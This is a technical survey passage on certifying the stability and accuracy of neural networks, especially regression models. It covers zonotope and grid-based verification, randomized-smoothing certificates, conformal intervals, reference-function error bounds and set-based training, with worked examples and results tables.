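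Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use zonotopes to describe pairs of nearby inputs. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they write

x = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e2
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e1 + 0.05e3

The shared coefficient e1 moves both inputs through the domain together, while e2 and e3 let them differ by up to 0.1. The tool, TwoSafe, verified a classifier with 500 ReLUs, while earlier work on the same property had reached only 15. It was tested only on classifiers, but it also bounds the difference between outputs, which a regression requirement needs.

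### Dividing the domain into cells

Another approach covers the domain with small boxes and bounds the output on each. MathWorks demonstrates this on an ACAS Xu network with five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The network has five output scores, one for each possible piece of advice. Dividing each input's range into 12 parts gives 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes.

For each cell, the software computes an interval for every score and uses the width of the widest interval as the cell's bound. The largest bound over all cells was about 205,590, and the computation took 28.3 seconds. Whether a bound this wide is acceptable depends on the scale of the scores and the tolerance.

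The cells are much larger than typical sensor noise. Each one spans about 5,060 feet of distance, 30 degrees in each angle and 92 or 100 feet per second in each speed. Halving every side doubles the number of cells once for each input, so five inputs give 2⁵ = 32 times as many. With cells of 100 feet, 1 degree and 10 feet per second, there would be about 10¹² of them, and processing them at the speed of the demonstration would take nearly four years.

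Bounding every cell does not prove global stability, because two inputs can be very close together but on opposite sides of a cell boundary. MathWorks proposes adding copies of the grid shifted by half a cell along every combination of coordinates, for 2⁵ = 32 grids in total. Any two inputs that differ by at most half a cell in each coordinate then share a box in at least one grid. The run with 32 grids took 480.7 seconds and gave the same largest width. However, the published code shifts the grids by a whole cell instead of half, so it checks the same boxes again and still misses pairs that straddle a boundary.

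For small ε, a solution that takes less computation is to enlarge each cell by ε on every side. If x is in the original cell, every x′ within ε of it is in the enlarged one, so a single grid is enough. Athavale and colleagues had to solve the same problem when splitting their input domain. They split the coefficients of the zonotope instead of the inputs, which makes the pieces overlap.

### Decision boundaries

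MathWorks also checked whether the network's advice stays the same within each cell. It proved this for 35.5% of the cells, all with the advice "Clear-of-Conflict". Smaller cells would raise this share, but never to 100%, because some cells always contain a boundary between two pieces of advice.

A classifier that uses more than one label on a connected domain cannot be robust at every input, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary have different labels and can be arbitrarily close together. In the worked example, the margin y + 2 is zero at (2, −1), so the input (2, −0.999) belongs to class A and (2, −1.001) to class B. The regression output changes by only 0.004 between these two inputs.

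A continuous output has no jumps, so it can be stable everywhere. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so for any tolerance δ > 0 the network is globally stable at the positive radius δ/L. This radius may be too small to be useful if the network is steep.

For classifiers, researchers have to weaken the requirement. Athavale and colleagues require two nearby inputs to have the same label only if the network is confident about both or, in a stricter version, about at least one. On part of the ACAS Xu domain with ε = 0.001, the tool TwoSafe proved the stricter version in 182 seconds at a 99% confidence threshold. At 70% it took 6,742 seconds, and at 60% it reached its two-hour limit without an answer.

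*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) instead requires a Lipschitz condition to hold with high probability for random pairs of nearby inputs. The condition applies to real-valued outputs, not labels, so for a classifier the paper applies it to the class probabilities. This version suits ordinary noise better than deliberate attacks because it allows rare pairs to violate the condition.

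Global stability is difficult to apply to regression because one tolerance δ has to suit the whole domain. If the true quantity is nearly constant in most of the domain but changes by 2 within a distance ε in one small part, δ must be about 2 for an accurate network to pass, which is too loose to reveal a problem in the flat part. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the domain and setting a separate δ for each part, as long as they also cover pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary.

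## Statistical certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for exact search or tight bound propagation. It runs the network many times on noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs, so it works with any architecture and needs no access to the weights. However, the guarantee applies only to the combined prediction, and because it is estimated from random samples, it has a small chance of being wrong.

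### From votes to real numbers

Researchers first developed the method for classifiers. A smoothed classifier runs the base network on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies very little, so a label with a clear majority keeps its majority.

One inequality makes this precise. Let σ be the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the noise in each input coordinate, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Suppose that some event, such as "the network answers A", has probability p for noisy copies of x0. For noisy copies of any x within L2 distance ε of x0, the probability of the same event lies between

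Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

The lower limit is the worst case, in which the event occurs exactly when the noisy input falls on one side of a flat boundary, and the shift moves the input directly away from that side. A shift of σ/2 can change a probability of 50% to anything between 30.9% and 69.1%. If label A gets 90% of the votes, it keeps its majority for any shift shorter than 1.28σ.

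Regression methods take the average or median of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, or count how many outputs fall in an accepted interval. They cannot use a vote because two noisy copies almost never give exactly the same number.

The guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original network. If σ = 0.5 in the worked example, averaging leaves the prediction at x0 = (1, 0) at 0 but lowers the prediction at (1, 0.75) from 1.5 to about 1.33. Engineers who rely on the certificate have to deploy the smoothed model, which runs the network many times for each prediction, and measure its accuracy again.

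### Averages of bounded outputs

Let g(x) be the average output over noisy copies of x. Without further information, nothing limits how far g can move, because the network might return an enormous value on a rare set of noisy inputs that becomes less rare after the shift. If every output lies between l and u, rescaling the outputs to run from 0 to 1 makes their average behave like a probability. With p = (g(x0) − l)/(u − l), the inequality above gives

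l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ g(x) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

This limits the L2 Lipschitz constant of g to about 0.4·(u − l)/σ, however steep the original network is. Computing this bound requires no analysis of the weights.

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the bound is too loose for most regression tasks because it depends on the output range and where the average sits within it, but not on how closely the noisy outputs agree. Suppose outputs can range from 0 to 100 and ε = σ/2. If the average at x0 is 50, the certificate allows any value from 30.9 to 69.1 at x, even if nearly all the noisy outputs were between 49 and 51. If the average is 5, it allows 1.6 to 12.6.

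### The median certificate

Chiang and colleagues therefore use the median. Suppose ε = σ/2 and t is the 69.1st percentile of the noisy outputs at x0. The noisy output at x0 is at most t with probability 69.1%, so the noisy output at x is at most t with probability at least Φ(0.5 − 0.5) = 50%. The median at x is therefore at most t and, by the same argument from below, at least the 30.9th percentile at x0.

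For any ε, the median at x lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x0. The smoothed model is locally stable if both percentiles are within δ of the median at x0. In the example with outputs from 0 to 100, the median can move by at most about 1 if the middle 80% of the outputs lie between 49 and 51. The other 20% can take any value, so the method doesn't require known limits on the output.

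For a linear function, the certificate is exact. If f(x) = 2x, the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 2σ, and the two percentiles lie 2ε below and above the median, which is the farthest the output can move when the input changes by at most ε.

Larger shifts require more extreme percentiles, such as the 15.9th and 84.1st for ε = σ and the 2.3rd and 97.7th for ε = 2σ. A finite sample only estimates these percentiles, so Chiang and colleagues choose a more extreme output from the sorted sample and use the binomial distribution to calculate the probability that it lies beyond the true percentile. They used σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies, for which the upper limit is the 92.5th percentile. The 1,850th sorted output estimates this percentile, but 99.999% confidence that the chosen output lies above it requires roughly the 1,900th.

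They applied the method to object detectors, which predict the corner coordinates of a box around each object in an image. A detection counted as certified if its label could not change and every box within the bounds overlapped the true box enough. Detectors return boxes in varying numbers and orders, so the researchers first had to sort and group them to compare the same object across noisy copies. They also used a separate network to remove most of the noise before detection.

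The guarantees came with a large loss of accuracy. A standard detector, YOLOv3, had an average precision of 48.7% on 5,000 images. Smoothing reduced this to about 32%, and the guaranteed value under attack was about 4%. An attack with 20 gradient steps reduced recall, the share of true objects found, by 1.1%. This suggests the guarantee is loose, although a stronger attack might have reduced recall further. Each prediction took 2,000 runs of the detector.

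### Outputs that stay in an accepted region

Another approach certifies how often the output is acceptable. In *RS-Reg* (2024), Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein let the user specify an accepted interval for each output and a probability P. The model passes if, for every x within ε of x0, a prediction made with fresh random noise falls in the interval with probability at least P.

This already gives a certificate for a single noisy run, without any averaging. If the output at x0 is acceptable with probability at least pA, the certified radius, meaning the largest ε that the guarantee covers, is

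R = σ·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(P))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.95 and P = 0.8, R is about 0.40. With several outputs, R is the smallest of their individual radii.

Averaging several runs should make the prediction steadier, but a single extreme output can pull the average out of the interval. Rekavandi and colleagues therefore again assume that outputs are bounded. Suppose the prediction is 15, outputs can range from 0 to 35, and a change of up to 6 is acceptable. If the acceptable outputs average 15, up to 30% of all outputs can be 35 before the average leaves the interval.

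The acceptable outputs might instead all lie at the edge of the interval, where one bad output is enough to push the average outside it. To cover this case, the researchers widen the interval for the average by a "discount factor". In a test on locating a camera from its image, they used a factor of 2, which widens a tolerance of 5 metres around the prediction to 15 metres. Averaging reduced the position error but gave smaller certified radii than the unsmoothed model. The researchers also estimated pA at a confidence level of only 75%.

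In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues remove the need for output limits and a wider interval. They sort the n noisy outputs, drop a fraction α from each end and average the rest. The result is the ordinary average when α = 0 and becomes the median as α approaches 1/2.

The proof is a counting argument. If at most αn outputs are unacceptable, trimming removes all of them, even if they are all at the same end. The remaining outputs lie in the accepted interval, so their average does too. So if each output is acceptable with probability q, the trimmed average is acceptable with at least the binomial probability that at most αn outputs are unacceptable.

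With q = 0.9 and 50 outputs, this probability is 0.94 for α = 0.15 and 0.99 for α = 0.2. With no trimming it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, because every output must then be acceptable. Trimming has to remove somewhat more than the expected share of bad outputs to improve on a single run.

To find the radius, the method works backwards from P to the q that the trimmed average needs, then uses q in place of P in the formula above. With 50 outputs, α = 0.4 and P = 0.8, each output only needs to be acceptable with a probability of about 0.65. In the earlier example, this raises R from 0.40 to about 0.63.

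Tests of the method on three outdoor scenes used the same camera-location system, again at 75% confidence. In each scene, trimming reduced the median error, using a measure that adds a 1.5-metre penalty when the tested radius exceeds the certified one. Some images received no certificate, including those with poor lighting or an obstructed view.

### Using the variance and the slope

An accepted-region certificate records only whether each output is inside or outside the interval. Zhang and Frank also use the size of the variation, and bound the deviation of the average g directly. Let C be the variance of the noisy outputs at x0, and let w be the probability density of the noise centred at x divided by that of the noise centred at x0. Then

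g(x) − g(x0) = E[(f − g(x0))·(w − 1)]

where the average E is over noisy copies of x0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such an average is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The first is √C and, for Gaussian noise, the second is sqrt(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1), so

|g(x) − g(x0)| ≤ sqrt(C)·sqrt(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the certified radius

R = σ·sqrt(log(1 + δ²/C))

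with the natural logarithm. Zhang and Frank reach this formula through the calculus of variations, which also identifies the worst possible base function. For σ = 0.5, C = 0.04 and δ = 0.2, the radius is about 0.416.

The variance does not show whether the outputs vary along a steady slope or irregularly. Zhang and Frank therefore add G, the length of the gradient of g at x0. The best linear fit to the noisy outputs has variance σ²G², which leaves C − σ²G² for the remainder. The factor w − 1 also splits into a linear part, with variance ε²/σ², and a remainder. The linear parts can contribute at most εG to the deviation, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainders gives

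|g(x) − g(x0)| ≤ sqrt(C − σ²G²)·sqrt(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²) + εG

The certified radius is the largest ε for which the right-hand side is at most δ. With the same σ, C and δ as before, it depends on G as follows.

| Gradient length G | Certified radius R |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.416 |
| 0 | 0.535 |
| 0.2 | 0.444 |
| 0.333 | 0.416 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |

A gentler slope can give a smaller radius. At G = 0.4, the slope accounts for all the variance, so the function is linear and moves by exactly 0.4ε. At G = 0.333, the mixture of slope and irregular variation is the worst possible for this variance, so knowing G does not enlarge the radius. Because the radius can rise or fall as G increases, Zhang and Frank estimate an interval for G and use the value in it that gives the smallest radius.

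In the worked example with σ = 0.5, C is about 0.87 and G about 1.84 at x0. For δ = 1.6, the variance alone gives a radius of 0.59, and adding the gradient raises it to about 0.71. The L2 Lipschitz constant of 2 gives 0.8. None of these radii reaches the corners of the original box, which are about 1.06 from x0.

Multiplying the noise in one noisy copy of the input by the network's output and dividing by σ² gives a rough estimate of the gradient. For an image, estimating every coordinate of the gradient accurately would take too many samples, so Zhang and Frank estimate G², the squared norm of the gradient, directly by averaging the dot products of estimates from different copies.

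Their confidence intervals use a normal approximation for these estimates, which is accurate only for large samples. The binomial calculation for the median is valid at any sample size. On one test image, Zhang and Frank found that the radius was within 10% of its large-sample value after 5,000 noisy copies and within 5% after 10,000.

### Experiments on rotated digits and ages

Zhang and Frank tested their method on a network that predicts the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of δ = 10°. They also used the known output range of −180° to 180°, which tightens the bounds further but requires a numerical solution. The table shows results for 100 images, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The last three columns give the percentage of images with a prediction within 10° of the truth and a certified radius of at least the stated size.

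| Certificate | Best σ | Mean radius | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.15 | Radius 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and output range | 0.06 | 0.090 | 81% | 2% | 1% |
| The same with the gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 80% | 39% | 7% |

Using the gradient more than doubled the mean radius because the method could then use much more noise. At σ = 0.5 and above, α-smoothing certified no images because too few noisy outputs fell in the accepted interval.

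This comparison is somewhat uneven because the "success probability", which Zhang and Frank set to 0.9 for every method, has two meanings. For α-smoothing it is the chance that a fresh prediction is acceptable, while for their own method it is the statistical confidence in the bound. Raising the confidence level would shrink their radii, and raising P would shrink those of α-smoothing, but not necessarily by the same amount.

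The radii are also small for box-shaped regions. A digit image has 784 pixels, so an L2 ball of radius 0.210 contains a box in which each pixel can change by 0.210/√784 = 0.0075, or about two of the 255 steps between black and white. Rekavandi and colleagues extend their certificates to L∞ with the same conversion, dividing by the square root of the number of inputs.

To test how tight the bounds were, Zhang and Frank searched for the smallest harmful perturbation with projected gradient descent at σ = 0.5. Attacks succeeded within the search limit on 82 images, at an average distance of 3.4 times the certified radius. On two images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, once at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute these two failures to estimation error, and note that the 2% failure rate is below the 5% their confidence level allows. An application that cannot tolerate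 such failures would need a much higher confidence level.

They also certified a network that estimates age from a photograph, with δ = 6 years. The mean radius was 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 images. α-smoothing still had the larger radius on 24 images, by an average of 0.23. All three methods did best at σ = 0.75, the highest noise level tested. This much noise can remove real differences between faces as well as harmful changes to the image, so a large radius is useful only if the smoothed age estimates are still accurate.

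### Where the accepted region is centred

Zhang and Frank object that RS-Reg and α-smoothing keep the smoothed output close to the base model's output, although users deploy the smoothed model. Their own certificate is centred on g(x0), the prediction the user sees.

The original papers only partly match this description. In both, Rekavandi and colleagues formally define robustness around the true value y. But in RS-Reg they also describe the attacker's aim as a large deviation from the base prediction f(x0), and in the α-smoothing paper they tell the user to set the region "around f(x)". Zhang and Frank state the objection more accurately in their appendix. They say the region needs a fixed centre, such as f(x0) or y, and that centring it on the smoothed prediction breaks the independence assumption because that prediction is itself random.

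The meaning of the certificate depends on where the region is centred. A region around y limits the prediction error, which engineers can check on test data but not in operation, where y is unknown. If the predictions at x0 and x are within δ of y, they can still differ by up to 2δ. A region around f(x0) can be used in operation, but it limits the distance from a prediction that the deployed model may never have made.

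Nevertheless, the α-smoothing proof does not depend on either centre. It requires only a convex region fixed before the method draws the noise used to estimate pA. An engineer can therefore certify deviations from the deployed prediction by computing the smoothed prediction from one batch of noisy copies, centring the interval on it, and estimating pA from a second, independent batch. The objection only rules out using the same batch for both steps.

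### Forecasts with several likely outcomes

Averaging can also make a prediction less realistic. A car waiting to turn left might go before an oncoming vehicle or after it. A good forecasting model gives both possibilities, but their average is a path that the car is unlikely to take.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) measured how well averaging works in practice. They attacked two forecasting models by slightly altering a vehicle's past path in ways that a real vehicle could drive. Their defence averaged 20 runs with noise added either to the recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. The table gives the average error in metres on recordings from German roundabouts, with noise equivalent to σ = 0.25 metres.

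| Model | Noise | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT | Positions | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| ADAPT | Controls | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

Smoothing greatly reduced the damage attacks did to Trajectron++, but tripled its error when there was no attack. For ADAPT, noise on the controls helped slightly, while noise on the positions did more harm than the attacks. The best type of noise depends on the model. The researchers did not compute certified radii, so these results were measured against one kind of attack and are not guarantees.

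Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) address the averaging problem in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*. They group similar noisy outputs into clusters, apply α-smoothing within each cluster, and pick one result at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. In the example, the forecast is then either an early turn or a late one.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the prediction stays within a set of boxes, one for each chosen cluster, for every input within ε. The calculation has to allow for perturbations that move outputs out of the box within their cluster or change the clusters' probabilities. On data from a driving simulator, the forecasts were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than with ordinary α-smoothing. This was measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability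 has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a task where a drone flew around obstacles, clustering reduced collisions by 90%.

This kind of guarantee is weaker than local stability. A small perturbation may switch the forecast from the early turn to the late one, and the certificate still holds if both paths are in the set. The guarantee suits a planner that accounts for every box, but not a controller that needs successive forecasts to be close.

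### Three kinds of probability

Two certificates can both come with a probability of 95% and yet guarantee very different things. The table separates the main cases.

| Guarantee | What is random | Does it cover every x within ε of x0? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on a smoothed median or mean | The noise samples used to compute the bound | Yes |
| Accepted region | Those samples, and fresh noise in each prediction | Yes, with probability P at each x |
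| Bound under random disturbances | The disturbance of the input | No |
| Conformal interval | The calibration data and the new input | No |

The certificates of Chiang and colleagues and of Zhang and Frank are worst-case bounds with a small chance of estimation error. When the estimates are correct, no perturbation within ε can move the ideal smoothed prediction by more than the bound. Each bound has its own chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of bounds. If each of 1,000 bounds is correct with probability 99.999%, they are all correct with probability at least 99%. If each is correct with probability 90%, about 100 could be wrong.

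A bound under random disturbances instead describes how often ordinary noise causes a large deviation. In the worked example, noise with σ = 0.25 moves the output by more than δ = 1 only about 4.5% of the time, but an attacker can choose (1, 0.75) and move it by 1.5 every time. The gap widens with the number of inputs. For a linear function of d inputs, typical random noise has length σ√d and moves the output by about σG, while a deliberate change of the same length can move it by σG√d. For a digit image, the deliberate change can move the output 28 times as far as the noise does.

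In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure robustness to random noise over a whole dataset. They repeatedly add random noise to the inputs, calculate the mean squared error each time, and report a level that the error stays below with 95% probability. They also define a version that uses the mean squared deviation between the predictions with and without noise. Because both measures average over the data, a large deviation at one input can go unnoticed. Their two regression datasets had only 31 points each, and they tested the networks on the training data, so the results illustrate the calculation but do not show how well it works on larger problems.

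The probabilistic Lipschitz condition of Mangal and colleagues also belongs in this group, since it concerns random pairs of nearby inputs. Their proposed algorithm first uses a sound approximation to find all the regions that might contain violations. It then samples mostly within those regions, so it needs fewer runs to estimate a rare event than it would if it sampled everywhere. They had not yet evaluated the algorithm when they published it.

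A conformal interval is meant to contain the true value for a typical new input. In the simplest version, an engineer measures the network's absolute prediction errors on 99 calibration examples held out from training and takes the 90th smallest, q. If a new example comes from the same source as the calibration data, its true value lies within q of the prediction with probability at least 90%. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one gives a wide interval.

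The 90% coverage is an average over typical inputs, so the interval may miss the true value much more often for an unusual group. The coverage is also guaranteed only if nobody has altered the new input. If a perturbation moves the prediction from 20 to 30, a conformal interval with q = 2 moves from 18–22 to 28–32 without indicating a problem.

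## Accuracy, reference functions and training for stability

A network that returns 20 for every input passes every stability test described so far. Its output deviation and Lipschitz constant are both 0, and input noise never changes its prediction. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. For example, a network that ignores an important input looks more stable than one that uses it. A stability proof must therefore come with evidence that the predictions are accurate, but test data can show accuracy only at the test inputs.

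### Bounding the error over a region

To cover every input in a region, engineers need a reference function r that gives the correct value at each one. Let e be the network's error at x0, and let ρ be the most that the reference moves from r(x0) within the region. If the network is locally stable with tolerance δ, then

|f(x) − r(x)| ≤ |f(x0) − r(x0)| + |f(x) − f(x0)| + |r(x) − r(x0)| ≤ e + δ + ρ

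With e = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the error is at most 1.0 anywhere in the region. The constant predictor no longer passes automatically. It has δ = 0, but if the true values run from 0 to 40, its error e reaches 20 at some nominal inputs.

The sum is often too pessimistic, because it allows for the network and the reference moving in opposite directions. Suppose the reference in the worked example is r = 2·x2. Then e = 0 and both functions move by up to 1.5, so the sum is 3, although the true error never exceeds 0.5. When r has a simple formula, a tool can bound f − r directly. Subtracting 2·x2 from the upper bound that CROWN computed for y gives

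y − 2·x2 ≤ −(1/6)x1 − (1/6)x2 + 5/12

In the box, x1 is at least 0.25 and x2 is at least −0.75, so the right-hand side is at most −1/24 + 1/8 + 5/12 = 0.5. The lower bound is −0.5 by symmetry. CROWN finds the exact error limit on this box, although it could not prove the stability limit δ = 1.6 there.

### Where a reference comes from

Some networks replace a calculation that engineers already trust. Ducoffe (2022) describes an Airbus network that is trained on a reference function to estimate an aircraft's braking distance. The network must not underestimate this distance, so the developers can shift all its predictions upwards after training, but this may make them much less accurate. Ducoffe therefore proposes adding an estimate of the shift to the training loss.

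The reference can also be a lookup table. The ACAS X collision-avoidance logic is a numeric table too large for certified aircraft hardware, so developers have proposed compressing it into neural networks (Julian, 2019, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The table gives the correct value at each grid point, and an interpolation rule can define r between grid points.

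Nobody has a formula that computes the correct output from the pixels of a camera image. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose using simulators to write specifications for networks that process these images. A simulator generates each image from a scene whose contents are known, so the correct output can be taken from the scene.

Often only labelled data exist, as with the ages of shellfish. The error is then known only at the data points, and even there the label may be slightly wrong. In a talk on networks that replace numerical simulations, Novello (2024) asks whether the network and its training points alone can give a bound on the maximum error. Novello's approach uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant. If the network has constant K, the true function has constant Kr, and the error at the nearest data point is e, the error at a distance d from that point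 is at most

e + (K + Kr)·d

For e = 0.2, K = Kr = 2 and d = 0.1, this gives 0.6. Designers can fix K, but they have to assume Kr. Two data points with very different labels can show that the assumed value is too small, but no finite dataset can show that it is large enough.

### Proving an error limit in every cell

With a reference, engineers can bound the error over a whole domain. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this for a network that looks at a 32 × 32 image of a road and estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. In their idealised scene, each image depends only on these two numbers. They divided the offsets from −40 to 40 units (a unit is about 5 cm) and the angles from −60° to 60° into 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1°. Their algorithm, Tiler, treats each cell as follows:

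1. The sides of the cell give the range [l, u] of correct values.
2. The geometry of the camera gives a range for every pixel, and so a box that contains every image from that cell.
3. A MILP solver finds the network's output range [l′, u′] over the box.
4. The error in the cell is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The last column shows the largest error that Yang and Rinard found by sampling.

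| Output | Proven error limit, whole domain | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units | 9.12 units |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The offset limit is large mainly because the network is actually inaccurate in a few places. Across 99% of the domain, the proven limit is below 2.65 units. A single test-error figure would not have shown where the network is inaccurate.

Even for a perfect network, step 4 can only prove that the error is at most 0.1, the width of the cell. Smaller cells tighten this limit but create more problems to solve. Cells wider than 0.2 also increased the total time, because they left many more ReLUs unsettled.

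The proof covers only images that the scene model can produce, which leaves out the shadows and other vehicles on a real road. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to check whether the model can produce a given image. They can check whether the image lies in one of the boxes from step 2. If it does, the prediction is guaranteed to be close to a correct prediction for some similar image.

Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, describes a related method developed by the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace. The method divides the input space into cells and uses a bound-propagation tool to try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each cell. Where the proof fails, the method samples or generates new data and divides the cell further, using heuristics that keep the amount of new data small.

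The method assumes that the network has few inputs, each with a known range, and that engineers can obtain new reference values when needed. A sampled value gives the reference at only one point, so a proof for the whole region also needs a limit on how far the reference can move between samples. In the error bound above, ρ is this limit, and smaller regions reduce it.

Clavière reports that the method verified a neural network for an avionics function. The summary of the talk does not give the error limit, the number of regions or the running time, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. The method will probably remain limited to networks with few inputs, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint report by the European aviation safety regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace, calls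 for more research on scaling formal methods to high-dimensional models.

### Training for a smaller guaranteed deviation

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by training it for stability. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that standard loss functions cannot guarantee safety because they evaluate a network at finitely many points. The methods below instead compute a guaranteed output range during training and penalise it.

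Kopetzki and Günnemann trained their small regression networks with the loss

prediction loss + max(0, widest output range − input range)

The penalty is zero for a network that meets the robustness requirement and 1.5 for the worked example. Training with the penalty narrowed the guaranteed ranges but raised the test error. Adding the penalty after normal training gave the same errors as using it from the start. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, kept the error at 0.20 on the abalone data and lowered it from 0.12 to 0.11 on the aerofoil data, but seemed to make the networks less stable.

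*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) tackles a larger task, locating the centre of a car's lane in a road image. The loss is zero if the prediction is within a tolerance of the label. Cheng set the tolerance to 10 pixels because two attempts to label the same image commonly differed by that much. To train for stability, the method lets each value at a late layer of the network vary by up to 0.01 and uses interval arithmetic to bound the output. It then averages how far the two ends of the output range lie outside the tolerance, and squares the result.

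This loss also penalises looseness in the bound. In the worked example, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2.5 to 2.5. If the label were 0 and the tolerance 1, this range would exceed the tolerance by 1.5 at each end, while the true range would exceed it by only 0.5. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the network easier to bound, even if its true deviation stays the same.

Cheng took the best six of 20 normally trained networks and trained them for another ten epochs (passes through the data) with the new loss. Average accuracy stayed about the same. Cheng then measured how strong a single-step gradient attack had to be to move a correct prediction by 80 pixels. Some networks became much harder to attack, while others hardly changed.

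This is weak evidence of guaranteed stability. A loss of zero would prove that small changes at the late layer keep every training prediction within tolerance, but Cheng notes that the loss never gets close to zero. Even a loss of zero would not establish an input radius ε, because a small change in the pixels can move the late layer by more than 0.01. The attack also has only one step, and the baseline networks did not get the ten extra epochs.

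Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, enclose the outputs in a zonotope and use the loss

(1 − τ)·(prediction loss at the centre) + (τ/ε)·(size of the zonotope)

The weight τ, from 0 to 1, sets the balance between accuracy and stability. For a single output, the size of the zonotope is the square root of the sum of its squared generators. The zonotope computed earlier for y has generators 1.25, 5/24 and −5/24, so its size is about 1.28. The guaranteed deviation is the sum of their absolute values, 1.667. The size is therefore not a bound on the deviation, but shrinking the generators reduces both the size and the guaranteed deviation.

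Koller and colleagues tested set-based training only on classifiers. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, they compared it with TRADES, which trains networks against attacks. TRADES networks resisted attacks on 98.40% of the test images, but a single zonotope calculation could not prove robustness for any of them. With set-based training, the same calculation succeeded for 95.89%. Training against attacks can therefore make a network stable in practice but still very hard to verify.

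They also report an average output-set size of 1.85 for their best network, against 276 for TRADES. Such comparisons are hard to interpret for classifiers, because multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the set's size but not the predicted labels. In regression, the target values fix the output's scale, so the same measurement would be more meaningful.

The table compares normal training with training for stability. For the digits, it compares τ = 0 with τ = 0.1.

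| Experiment | Task | Change in accuracy or error | Change in guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetzki and Günnemann | Age of abalone | Error 0.20 to 0.24 | Narrower ranges, shown only as a plot |
| Kopetzki and Günnemann | Noise of an aerofoil | Error 0.12 to 0.18 | Narrower ranges, shown only as a plot |
| Cheng | Centre of a lane | Similar on average | Not reported |
| Koller and colleagues | Digits (classifier) | Accuracy 98.87% to 97.57% | Proved robust: 89.40% to 94.03% |

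More recent work has extended set-based training to other networks with real-valued outputs. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates* applies it to functions that prove a physical system cannot enter an unsafe state. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it to controllers and reports that they remain verifiable for large perturbations, whereas controllers trained on attacks improve only against the attack used in training. Neither task has labelled target values, so these papers do not show how the method affects prediction error.

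*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) presents a method that limits how much outliers and contamination in the training data affect what the network learns. The method does not bound how far a prediction moves when the input is perturbed, though the paper's title may suggest a closer match to that problem.

### When stability costs accuracy

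For classifiers, Koller and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as fundamental, and their digit results partly support this. Raising τ from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and raised proven robustness by 4.6 points. At τ = 0.3, both were lower than at τ = 0. But the trade-off is not universal. When Kopetzki and Günnemann trained a classifier of clothing images for robustness, its accuracy rose from 91% to 92%.

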